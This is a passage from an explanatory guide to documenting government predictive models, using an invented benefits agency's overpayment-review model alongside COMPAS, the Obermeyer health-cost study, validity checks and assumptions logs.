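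By contrast, a tool that only recommends which official should handle an application, without evaluating eligibility, falls outside the benefits category. A supplier could build this tool and one that evaluates eligibility from much the same data, so a reader can't classify a tool from a statement that describes the software but not its use.

These guidelines still appeared to be in draft in early December 2026, and the Commission may change the text. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But an agency has little to lose by following the draft on this point, since a concrete and consistent description of purpose is useful whatever the final version contains.

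### From model cards to use cases

Developers were filling in an "intended use" field before any AI law required one. Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed the field in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), as part of a short document to accompany a trained model. They divided it into primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses, and based the last partly on warning labels on food and toys. Their example card for a smile detector allows describing pictures to blind people and playful uses such as putting cartoon smiles on photos. It rules out detecting emotions, because the labels on the training photos recorded how the faces looked, not what people felt.

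That exclusion is good because it includes the reason. Someone who wants to use the smile detector in job interviews can see why the result would be worthless, which they couldn't learn from an exclusion like "Not for high-risk uses".

A model card describes a model, but different offices can use the same model for different purposes. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca, Baldassarri and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a document that describes a particular use. It combines a type of diagram from software engineering, which shows who interacts with a system and for what, with a template for recording the intended purpose and the level of risk under the AI Act. A public body needs this second kind of document because it is responsible for how the model is used and often hasn't built it.

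British public bodies answer similar questions when they publish a transparency record. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the government's guidance on completing one, includes an invented council that uses a tool to allocate secondary school places. The answers are spread over several fields, and together they cover most of the eight elements:

- The tool applies the admissions criteria to every child in the main annual round, about 3,000 a year. Staff continue to handle admissions during the school year by hand.
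- The case officer sees a recommended allocation, an explanation of how each factor contributed, and a map with the home addresses of successful and unsuccessful applicants.
- The admissions team and the schools check the allocation, officers can override it, and a director approves it before families hear the result.
- The tool replaces a set of spreadsheets that depends heavily on one employee's knowledge.

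The field for the previous process is useful here because readers will judge the tool differently if they know that the alternative is a fragile spreadsheet rather than a careful committee. The council considered keeping the spreadsheets but rejected this because the system could fail if one employee left.

The human check is harder to judge because the example includes no figure for how long it takes. The council expects to save four weeks' work for five full-time employees, so its "sense check" of 3,000 allocations must take far less time than the old process did. A real council should record the hours spent on the check, because glancing at a map is not the same safeguard as reviewing each child's allocation.

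The answers on scope and decision-making also list no forbidden uses. One of the tool's two models estimates each child's travel time to school, and the council's transport office might want to use those estimates to decide which children get a free bus pass. That may be a good idea, but nobody has checked whether the estimates are accurate enough for a decision that costs some families several hundred pounds a year.

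### Finding the misuses in advance

The invented agency identifies uses like the bus pass by asking people outside the project team who else would want the model's output. It asks outsiders because the developers mostly know the use they designed for. The agency's fraud investigators would like a list of the highest scores. A neighbouring housing authority might ask for the scores of its own tenants. A manager could average the scores of the claims each official has approved and treat the result as a measure of carelessness, using a model of claims to judge employees.

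The agency then considers what will happen when reviewers fall behind. They can check 4,000 files a year. If a quarter of the posts stay vacant, 500 flagged claims will be waiting after six months, and about 400 of them will be in order. Somebody will suggest suspending payments on every queued claim until a reviewer is free, or sending a standard letter that demands documents within a fortnight and treats no reply as an admission. Either measure would penalise people on the basis of a flag that is wrong four times out of five.

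Staff hurried by their workload may also start treating claims as verified if the model doesn't flag them, even though the unflagged claims include 1,200 overpayments a year.

The third question is which decision comes next. After the review, officials decide whether the claimant was overpaid, then recover the money, then perhaps make a fraud referral, and later consider the claimant's next application. Officials at each of these stages have a file that once carried a score. They can easily look at the score, and may feel negligent if they don't. The agency should also consider the decision before the review, because a score computed a day earlier could influence the original award.

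For each misuse it finds, the agency can either adopt the use, by adding it to the statement and assessing its risks, or exclude the use and add a barrier to it. An exclusion is weak if it relies only on people having read the record, as a case from Wisconsin shows.

### How a treatment score reached a prison sentence

COMPAS uses a questionnaire to score how likely people are to commit further crimes. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments decide on placement, supervision and treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012, and its scores soon appeared in the reports that judges receive before sentencing.

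Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for the judge included a COMPAS chart with three bars, on a scale from one to ten, all showing a high risk. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

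The prosecutor nevertheless presented the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. He appealed, arguing that using the score had violated his right to due process. An expert witness testified on his behalf that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment.

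The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Its opinion, published by FindLaw as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, is rather like a statement of intended use, but the court wrote it after use of the tool had spread. A judge may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of probation and supervision. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

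The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits in writing, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores come from data on groups and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
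- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These are good warnings, and most of them belong in any record of a predictive model. The permitted and forbidden uses are less convincing because they overlap. Diverting a low-risk offender from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison. If a low score can keep one defendant out, a defendant with a high score loses that chance, and the judge has used the score for the purpose the court forbids. An agency makes the same mistake when it lets a score speed up "safe" claims but forbids using it to slow down others.

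The sentence stood mainly because the trial judge said at a later hearing that it would have been the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That may be true, as Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that the sentence would have been unobjectionable if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge had cited the tools as a reason at sentencing, and nobody can now establish how much they affected the sentence. The prosecutor and the judge both brought up the score even though the report containing it also included a warning against this use.

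Two of the judges who agreed with the result wrote separately about what the court had left unclear. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack observed that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and said that a sentencing judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had refused to hear from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. She would have required sentencing judges to state the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

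Roggensack's distinction is sound in law but almost impossible to check, because both words describe a judge's thinking. "Support" and "inform" in an agency's statement are hard to check for the same reason. The agency would do better to write down things a colleague could observe, such as who can open the score and what has to be in the file before a payment changes.

### The agency's second attempt

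The agency now replaces its sentence with a table.

| Element | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which claims the review team checks for overpayment |
| Population | New claims, about 40,000 a year, except those from terminally ill people, which a separate team handles |
| Moment | Once per claim, on the night after the first payment |
| Output shown | Claims above the threshold, about 4,000 a year, enter the review queue in date order, without a score or rank |
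| Who sees it | Reviewers see the queue; two analysts can read the scores in order to monitor the model |
| Permitted action | A reviewer reads the file and may ask the claimant for documents; payments continue meanwhile |
| Forbidden actions | The five excluded uses listed below |
| Current process | Team leaders pick 4,000 claims a year with a checklist; reviewers find 480 overpayments |

It adds the excluded uses, each with the obstacle that is supposed to prevent it:

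1. Nobody suspends, reduces or reclaims a payment because of a flag. The payment system accepts a change only with a reviewer's written finding about the claim.
2. Nobody refers a claimant to the fraud team because of a score. Investigators have no access to the scores and receive a case only after a reviewer has found evidence.
3. Nobody uses a score to decide a claim, including a later claim by the same person. The score store has no connection to the software that handles applications.
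4. Managers do not use scores to evaluate staff. The analysts produce no figures by official.
5. The agency does not share scores with other bodies. Requests go to the responsible owner, who can agree only after a new assessment.

A team leader with 500 files in the queue can no longer use the record to justify suspending payments. A fraud investigator who wants the model's scores knows whom to ask and what the answer will be. An auditor can test each obstacle to misuse, for example by trying to enter a payment change without a finding.

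The table still doesn't prevent reviewers from knowing that every file in their queue scored above the threshold. They don't see the scores, but only files above the threshold reach them. DWP deals with this in its advances model by mixing in requests from a control group. The agency could do the same with randomly chosen claims, though this would take some reviews away from more likely cases. If it decides against this, it should give the reason in the record.

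### When somebody has a better idea

A narrow statement of permitted uses can rule out helpful ones. Suppose the agency's advice team notices that many overpayments start with a misunderstood question about irregular earnings. The team would like to phone claimants with high scores and help them correct the form before a debt builds up. This would probably do more good than the reviews, but the table doesn't allow it. The public has already paid for the model, and each month of delay leaves some claimants with more to repay. The Wisconsin court similarly thought that COMPAS, a tool built for corrections officers, might also help judges keep low-risk people out of prison.

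The advice team can use the model for its phone calls, but only after a new assessment. Article 27(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, lets the agency build on its earlier rights assessment if the cases are similar. The population and the software stay the same, but the person who sees the output, the permitted action and the harm from a wrong flag all change. A wrong flag would now lead to an unnecessary phone call and perhaps make a claimant feel accused. The agency would also need a rule on whether advisers may tell the reviewers what they hear on the calls. This work would take a few days if the original record is good.

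A broad statement would have saved those few days, but somebody would still have had to find out whether 3,200 unneeded calls a year are acceptable and what advisers may do with an admission made on the phone. Probably nobody would have asked, because permission would already have been granted.

Agencies that insist on narrow statements of use should decide quickly on proposals for reuse. If a new assessment takes a year because it waits for a committee, staff will drop good ideas or carry them out without approval, which is how a model's use widens after launch. Agencies can prepare for these decisions by listing likely future uses in the record as "not yet permitted", so that the developers can include them in their tests.

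Even a quick assessment can end in a refusal. The advice team wants to find people who have misunderstood a form, but the model learned from overpayments that reviewers had found, which may involve different people.

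## Justifying the choice of what to predict

The invented agency wants to find the claims it has overpaid, but its database doesn't record which claims those are. The closest field records whether a reviewer found an overpayment. The developers use this field as the target variable, but officials will still read a flag as a sign of overpayment. Part 3 of the record has to establish how far a high score indicates an actual overpayment.

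### What the agency's data leave out

Reviewers who skim a bank statement miss overpayments, so the database lists some overpaid claims as correct. Appeals overturn some findings of overpayment, but nobody updates the field that records them. That field has the same value whether the debt is one day's benefit or three months'. It also doesn't show whether the claimant lied, the claimant misread the form, or a clerk typed the wrong figure. A high score can't mean "dishonest", because the training data doesn't record dishonesty.

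A bigger problem is that most claims have no label, meaning no recorded outcome for the model to learn from. Team leaders have used their checklist to pick 4,000 claims a year for review, and nobody knows whether the agency paid the other 36,000 correctly. Developers have two obvious ways to handle the unreviewed claims, and both can cause serious errors.

Training data can count every unreviewed claim as correct. Suppose 10,000 claims come from self-employed people and 10,000 from employees, and the agency overpays 5% of each group. Team leaders use a checklist that treats self-employment as a warning sign, so they send 2,000 self-employed people and 500 employees to review. If they pick no better than chance within each group, reviewers find 100 overpayments among the self-employed and 25 among the employees. Self-employed people now look four times as risky in the data, and the model will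 send even more of them to review.

Alternatively, the developers can leave out the unreviewed claims and train and test the model only on claims that a team leader found suspicious. Reviewers found overpayments in 12% of those claims, compared with 5% of all claims. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, the agency's model would have a precision of 39% in this test, compared with 20% on all claims, and a supplier could report the higher figure in good faith.

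Other fields also observe outcomes only for some cases. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, and a child protection agency normally removes a child from home only after an investigation. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites a lending study in which tests on approved applicants understated how much the model's performance differed between groups.

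### A validity check

Coston and colleagues call a model valid if it predicts what its users think it predicts. They sketch a set of open questions for developers, managers, frontline staff and the people affected to discuss together. They avoid a yes-or-no checklist because a list of steps to complete before release takes it for granted that the release will happen. The invented agency works through their questions in this order:

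1. Describe the decision and what would make it a success. The agency chooses 4,000 claims to check, and it succeeds if reviewers spend their time on overpaid claims and leave other claimants alone.
2. Imagine an oracle that can answer anything, and write down what you would ask it about each case. The agency would ask, "Did we pay this person more than the rules allow?"
3. Compare the oracle's answer with the outcomes in the data, and work out for whom they differ most. The agency considers fraud convictions, but these depend on which cases prosecutors take. The amount it recovers depends on whether the claimant can afford to repay. An overpayment found at review comes closest, though it misses more among claimants whose papers are hard to check.
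4. Ask who has a label, and whether the decision itself changes the outcome. In child protection, an investigation may bring help that prevents harm. A model trained on what happened afterwards could then rate exactly those families as safe. The agency avoids this difficulty, because opening a review doesn't alter whether the first payment was too high. It does have labels only for claims that the checklist selected.
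5. Give a plausible reason why each input should be related to the oracle's answer. Irregular earnings pass this test easily, while the office that handled the claim does not.
6. Compare the people in the training data with the people the model will score. The checklist matters here again, as do any changes to the form or the rules since the reviews took place.
7. State what the model adds to the information officials already have, and decide whether that is worth the gaps found so far.

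Argument can't fix the fourth answer, so the agency collects better labels. Before launch, it uses 1,000 of the year's 4,000 reviews on claims drawn at random, and has two experienced reviewers check each one. They find 50 overpayments, which matches the base rate of 5%. The checklist would have found about 120 in the same number of reviews, so the agency misses about 70 overpayments that it would otherwise have caught. But it can now test the model on a random sample of claims. The model flags 100 of the 1,000 claims, including 20 of the 50 overpaid ones.

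These figures are rough because the sample contains only 50 overpayments. If the agency overpays 2,000 claims a year, the forecast is that the model would find 800 of them, but it could plausibly find from about 550 to 1,080. The low end is still slightly more than the checklist's 480.

Coston and colleagues had not yet tried out their questions with agencies, and they say that passing a validity check is not enough to justify using a model. A model can measure the right thing and still be unfair or useless. The check is most helpful for rejecting a bad target early, before anyone has spent much money on it.

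### When health costs stood in for health needs

In a well-known failure, a large American academic hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its software predicted how much their care would cost. Hospitals and insurers use such commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined this widely used product, drawing on its scores, inputs and target, and on the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015.

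The software predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital selected patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, and to a lack of trust and unequal treatment by doctors. Leaving race out of the software's inputs had not prevented the problem.

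The researchers then trained three models in the same way and changed only the target. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of the hospital's total costs | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

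The choice among the three targets nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, although all three sound reasonable.

The study's better-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the proportion of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, based on how ill they turned out to be. That information isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

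Doctors corrected little of the bias, although the software referred every patient above the 55th percentile to them for consideration. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did, but picked them at random. An agency that has chosen a poor target therefore can't count on its reviewers to make up for it.

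Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later examined what to do when no better target is available, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but including it can lower the scores of patients who are ill and have spent little.

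Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs generally still help if the target differs from the truth only by random error. Inputs can do harm when they affect how often somebody records the outcome but have little to do with the outcome itself. For the invented agency, the office is such an input. If one office has unusually thorough reviewers, they find more overpayments, and the model would send that office's claimants to review more often even though the agency overpays them no more than anyone else. The agency therefore removes the office from the inputs.

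Two further papers propose ways to detect a bad target before launch. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends a "proxy audit", in which the developer and the user ask what the target measures and for whom, and compare it with clinical data for each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a statistical method to 1,024 patients, about 3% of the health cost data, and concluded that this sample was enough to pick the least biased target. Both tests used a case whose answer was already known, which makes success easier. But using a small sample fits the advice of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues to collect the true outcome for a small group, as the agency did with its 1,000 reviews, if collecting it for everyone costs too much.

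### The argument against predicting at all

Some critics doubt that a better target would be enough. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, consider tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the health cost software. They looked for seven flaws:

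- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool scores.
- Nobody can predict individual social outcomes very accurately.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that technical adjustments can't fully remove.
- A real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time that the tool saves.
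- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every tool they examined. They conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default, and that developers and the bodies using them must show why a particular tool is acceptable. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a tool is in use.

The first flaw is the hardest to fix with better data. A model may correctly predict that two students will drop out of college, one because she is failing her courses and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring could help her but not him, and the college can't tell them apart by their scores. A decision can also change the outcome, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Economists who favour prediction have answered that some decisions are like choosing whether to carry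 an umbrella, which requires only a forecast and doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem that simple.

The researchers' evidence is stronger on how common the flaws are than on whether agencies should give up the tools. Partial evidence can come from a related tool or from the researchers' own reasoning, and all seven entries for one tool, which prices life insurance, rest on partial evidence. The researchers also didn't rate the caseworkers and rules that the tools replaced. Caseworkers' mistakes also differ between groups, and claimants learn what to say to caseworkers.

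The invented agency's model doesn't quite fit the definition, because the overpayment has already happened when the model scores the claim. The model learns to reproduce reviewers' earlier findings, so it misses what they missed. Choosing files to check is closer to the umbrella example than most public decisions are, but the score doesn't show that a review is the best response. If the confusing question about irregular earnings causes many of the overpayments, a clearer form might prevent more of them than 4,000 reviews can find.

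### A trial in child protection

The best evidence against Wang and colleagues' position comes from a tool closely related to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, one of the eight they criticise. A child protection agency in Colorado investigates about 30% of the reports it receives, and teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to choose which ones. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, reflecting the likelihood that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. For the other households, the team decided without the score, as before. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

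Foster care is an imperfect stand-in for harm, partly because it depends on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills therefore measured outcomes with hospital records that the developers had not used. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries (about 0.03 fewer per child, from an average of 0.17), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (p = 0.046).

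The teams investigated different children, but they didn't investigate more families or favour children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than their counterparts in the comparison group. The score summarised a family's history, which probably left the teams more time to discuss the new report and what had changed at home. A child with a high score might also have been investigated only months before, so another investigation would add little. The social workers were thus judging where an intervention would help, which Wang and colleagues say a prediction can't do.

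The result is encouraging but tentative. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. Differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others seemed to shrink by 50% to 80%, but these estimates are not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper overstated their certainty because of a problem with a software command. Only 170 of the children were Black. The result could also have arisen because seeing any number at all reminded the teams to consider the family's history. One of the tool's developers helps to lead the research programme that the study belongs to.

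Earlier field studies, as Grimon and Mills summarise them, are less conclusive. Two comparisons of child protection agencies before and after they adopted a tool found that racial gaps in interventions narrowed, but the effects on children's welfare were less clear. Another randomised study found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but could not reliably detect effects on the children.

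Together, this is decent evidence that a score with an imperfect target can help trained people who have other information and are free to disagree with it. It is weak evidence for the invented agency's plan, in which the score alone fills the queue. To follow the trial more closely, the agency would show team leaders the score next to their checklist and let them choose the claims. Its statement of intended use doesn't allow that, so the change would need a new assessment.

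### The agency's entry

The agency can now complete part 3.

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Target | An overpayment that a reviewer found and that no appeal has overturned |
| Meaning of a flag | The claim is more likely than most to contain an overpayment, of any size and from any cause; four out of five flagged claims are in order |
| Reasons for the choice | Closest available answer to the oracle question; less dependent on prosecutors or on claimants' ability to repay than the other candidates |
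| Known gaps | Training labels come only from claims the checklist picked; reviewers miss some overpayments; no information on cause |
| Evidence | 1,000 random claims with two reviewers each; the model flagged 20 of the 50 overpaid claims |
| Removed input | The office that handled the claim |

It also records the alternatives and what each would achieve in 4,000 reviews. One is a new points score that adds up the answers to five questions about the claim. The agency tries it because simple formulas often do nearly as well as complex models. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two inputs was about as accurate as COMPAS, which could use 137.

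| Way of choosing claims | Overpayments found | Correct claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 200 | 3,800 |
| Current checklist | 480 | 3,520 |
| Points score | 700 (estimate) | 3,300 |
| Model | 800 (estimate) | 3,200 |

Random selection finds the fewest overpayments, but it treats every claimant alike and produces labels that the agency can trust. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery where resources are scarce. Here, that could mean drawing at random from all claims with at least one warning sign. The agency rejects this as its main method but keeps a small random sample for testing.

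The points score is a stronger alternative. In the random sample, the gap between 700 and 800 is only two or three overpaid claims, too few to show that the model is better. A reviewer could also explain the points score to a claimant in a minute. The responsible owner chooses the model anyway and records that its advantage is unproven. In the first year, the agency will pay for 300 extra reviews of claims that only the points score would have flagged, and compare them with claims that only the model flagged. If the model finds no more overpayments than the points score, the agency will switch to the points score.

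The last alternative is to have no model and spend the money on a clearer form. The agency can't put a number on this option because nobody has tested a new form. It therefore enters "unknown" and asks the advice team to test a rewritten earnings question on 2,000 randomly chosen new claimants.

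## Writing down the assumptions behind the risk estimate

The responsible owner has chosen the model based on a forecast that 4,000 reviews a year will find 800 overpayments and put 3,200 people with correct claims through a check. The forecast comes from a single test on 1,000 claims. It will hold next year only if several things stay the same, such as the wording of the claim form and the number of reviewers. Part 4 of the record, the assumptions log, lists them.

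### What counts as an assumption

A usable assumption is one that could turn out to be false. If the model found 40% of overpayments in the test, that figure is a result, and the assumption is that the model will also find 40% next year. "The agency values fairness" isn't a usable assumption, because no observation could contradict it.

Assumptions can be numbers or methods. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security and net zero modelling*, a set of British templates, classifies beliefs about how people behave as methods. The department's *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025) tells analysts to log implicit assumptions too, such as the belief that people make rational economic decisions. Implicit assumptions are hard to find because analysts often don't remember making them. Analysts can look for them by asking what could halve or double each figure in the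 forecast.

An assumption can be checked only if it is worded specifically. "The data are of good quality" is too vague to check, but a reviewer can use time stamps to check that "every input was already on file on the night the model scored the claim".

The agency's log has seven columns:

- Statement: one sentence that could be false.
- Evidence: the test, document or count behind it, or the word "none".
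- Confidence: high, medium or low.
- Person responsible: a name, not a team.
- What would show it false: a specific observation, with a number where possible.
- Monitoring: who looks for that observation, where and how often.
- Effect if false: what would happen to claimants and to the forecast.

The *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft template for British government analysts, has fields matching most of these columns. It also has a useful field for other assumptions that the entry depends on, and one for the range around a numerical value. It has a date for the next review but no field for the observation that would show the assumption is false. Without that field, the reviewer won't know what to look for and will probably just renew the entry.

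### From a rail franchise to the AQuA Book

British officials began to take such logs seriously after an expensive failure in 2012, when the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, said errors in models had contributed to bidders being given incorrect information. The government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to review how departments check their models.

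HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that each business-critical model have a single senior responsible owner. The owner should confirm that the checks were appropriate, that the model's users understand its risks, limitations and major assumptions, and that they use the results properly. If the owner can't confirm this, nobody should use the model until the problem is fixed. The part about users is the most demanding, because the owner has to vouch for what other people understand and can't do that just by filing a list of assumptions.

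The review led to the AQuA Book, the government's guidance on analysis, first published in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), also covers machine learning. It defines an assumptions log as a register of assumptions that have been assessed for risk and signed off by an appropriate group or stakeholder. Each entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, give its date and the reason for it, and name the people who made and approved it. Someone independent of the analyst must check the analysis. The guidance also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model or its data without a review.

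The AQuA Book covers every kind of government analysis, from pension forecasts to flood maps, so it mostly uses "effect" to mean the effect on the result. A benefits agency also has to record the effect on claimants.

Practice has improved slowly. *Financial modelling in government* (National Audit Office, 2022) reports that, nine years after Macpherson, departments listed 962 business-critical models, but only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register of theirs. The public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models that the auditors sampled. The auditors' later guide, *Framework to review models*, reports that they still found unrealistic assumptions, optimism bias and too little testing of what happens when inputs change. Neither finding shows how many of the weak models had a log, so it's unclear whether logs don't prevent these weaknesses or analysts don't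 keep them.

### Seven entries for the invented agency

The agency writes one entry for each kind of assumption its forecast depends on. The table gives job titles where the real log would have names, and it combines the monitoring with the result that would show that the assumption is false.

| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Person responsible | Check, and result that shows it false | Effect if false |
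|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: every input was on file on the night the model scored the claim | Time stamps on 500 old claims; high | Lead developer | Quarterly check of time stamps; any late input | The model finds fewer overpayments than in the test |
| Stability: the rules and the form stay as they were in the training claims | No rule change planned, but a new question is on trial; low | Head of benefit policy | Notice before every change; any change | Nobody knows the error rates until a new test |
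| Base rate: the agency overpays 5% of claims | 50 of 1,000 random claims; medium | Monitoring analyst | Random sample and monthly findings; details below | More people reviewed for each overpayment found |
| Claimants: at least 90% answer a request for documents in time | 94% did last year; medium | Head of reviews | Monthly count; below 90% | Reviewers record debts for people who owe nothing |
| Officials: reviewers close a flagged claim that is in order | None; low | Head of training | Second reading of closed and disputed files; more than one wrong finding in 20 | Claimants repay money they don't owe |
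| Capacity: staff finish 4,000 reviews a year and decide appeals within eight weeks | 4,000 reviews last year, appeals untested; medium | Director of operations | Weekly count; any appeal older than eight weeks | Wrong findings stand for months |
| Legal authority: the law allows the agency to select claims by score | Written opinion from the agency's lawyer; high | Chief legal adviser | New reading after any change in law or process; contrary advice or ruling | The agency has to suspend the model, and claimants can challenge past reviews |

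The entry on data guards against a common mistake, which is training the model on information it won't have when it scores new claims. Officials often add details to a file during a review, such as a corrected wage. If the training data includes those details, the model will perform better in testing than in use.

The agency itself is about to break the stability assumption, because the advice team will try out a rewritten earnings question on 5% of the year's claims. The model was built without any answers to the new question. Until someone has tested it on them, the agency excludes those claims from the model's population and reviews a few of them at random.

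The entry on capacity includes appeals because the model is likely to increase them. Last year reviewers found 480 overpayments. If they now find 800 and the same share of claimants appeal, the appeals team will have two-thirds more cases. Nobody had consulted that team before the log existed. The backlog at which the owner must suspend the model is a stop condition, so it belongs in part 6.

### If overpayments halve

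Suppose the new question works so well that the agency adopts it for everyone, and overpayments fall from 5% of claims to 2.5%. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the calculation for 40,000 claims, 1,000 of them overpaid, is:

overpayments found = 0.40 × 1,000 = 400

correct claims flagged = 39,000 × 3,200 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 3,284

precision = 400 ÷ (400 + 3,284) ≈ 11%

At an overpayment rate of 5%, the agency reviewed four correct claims for every overpayment it found. It now reviews about eight correct claims for each overpayment, although fewer people are overpaid, as intended.

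Comparing the model with random selection hides this decline. At a base rate of 5%, the model's precision of 20% was four times that of random selection. At 2.5%, its precision of 10.9% is about 4.3 times as high. A supplier could truthfully report that the model's advantage over chance had grown, even though its flags had become only about half as likely to be correct.

The test found 50 overpayments in a sample of 1,000 claims, so the current base rate could plausibly lie between about 3.8% and 6.5%.

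| Base rate | Overpayments found | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 1,040 | 3,149 | 25% |
| 5% | 800 | 3,200 | 20% |
| 3.8% | 608 | 3,240 | 16% |
| 2.5% | 400 | 3,284 | 11% |

The analyst can watch for a fall in the base rate by counting the overpayments that reviewers find among flagged claims. They should find about 67 a month if the assumed rate holds, and about 33 if it falls to 2.5%. A drop that large shows up within weeks, but it could have other causes. The model may have got worse, or tired reviewers may be missing more overpayments.

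The second way is to review claims picked at random from all those the agency receives. The agency pays for 25 of these reviews a month, in addition to those in the queue. The model doesn't affect which claims are picked, so the reviews measure the base rate directly. They do so slowly, because a year's sample would contain only about 15 overpayments at a base rate of 5%, and seven or eight at 2.5%. The log therefore lists the monthly findings as the warning sign and the random sample as a way to help explain it.

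The calculation itself assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same. A clearer question would mostly prevent honest mistakes about irregular earnings. If overpayments from those mistakes were the easiest for the model to detect, recall would fall too, and even 11% would be optimistic. The analyst records that the base rate depends on the form, so that anyone who changes one entry also checks the other.

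### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Having a human make the final decision, which agencies often cite in response to worries about errors, can correct only some of those errors. In the invented agency, it can help the 3,200 people whose correct claims the model flags, but reviewers never see the 1,200 overpayments that the model misses.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. The official overseeing the tool then gets the blame for the tool's errors. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence, before launch, that its form of oversight works. The public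 could then review that justification.

Experiments give him a good deal of support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

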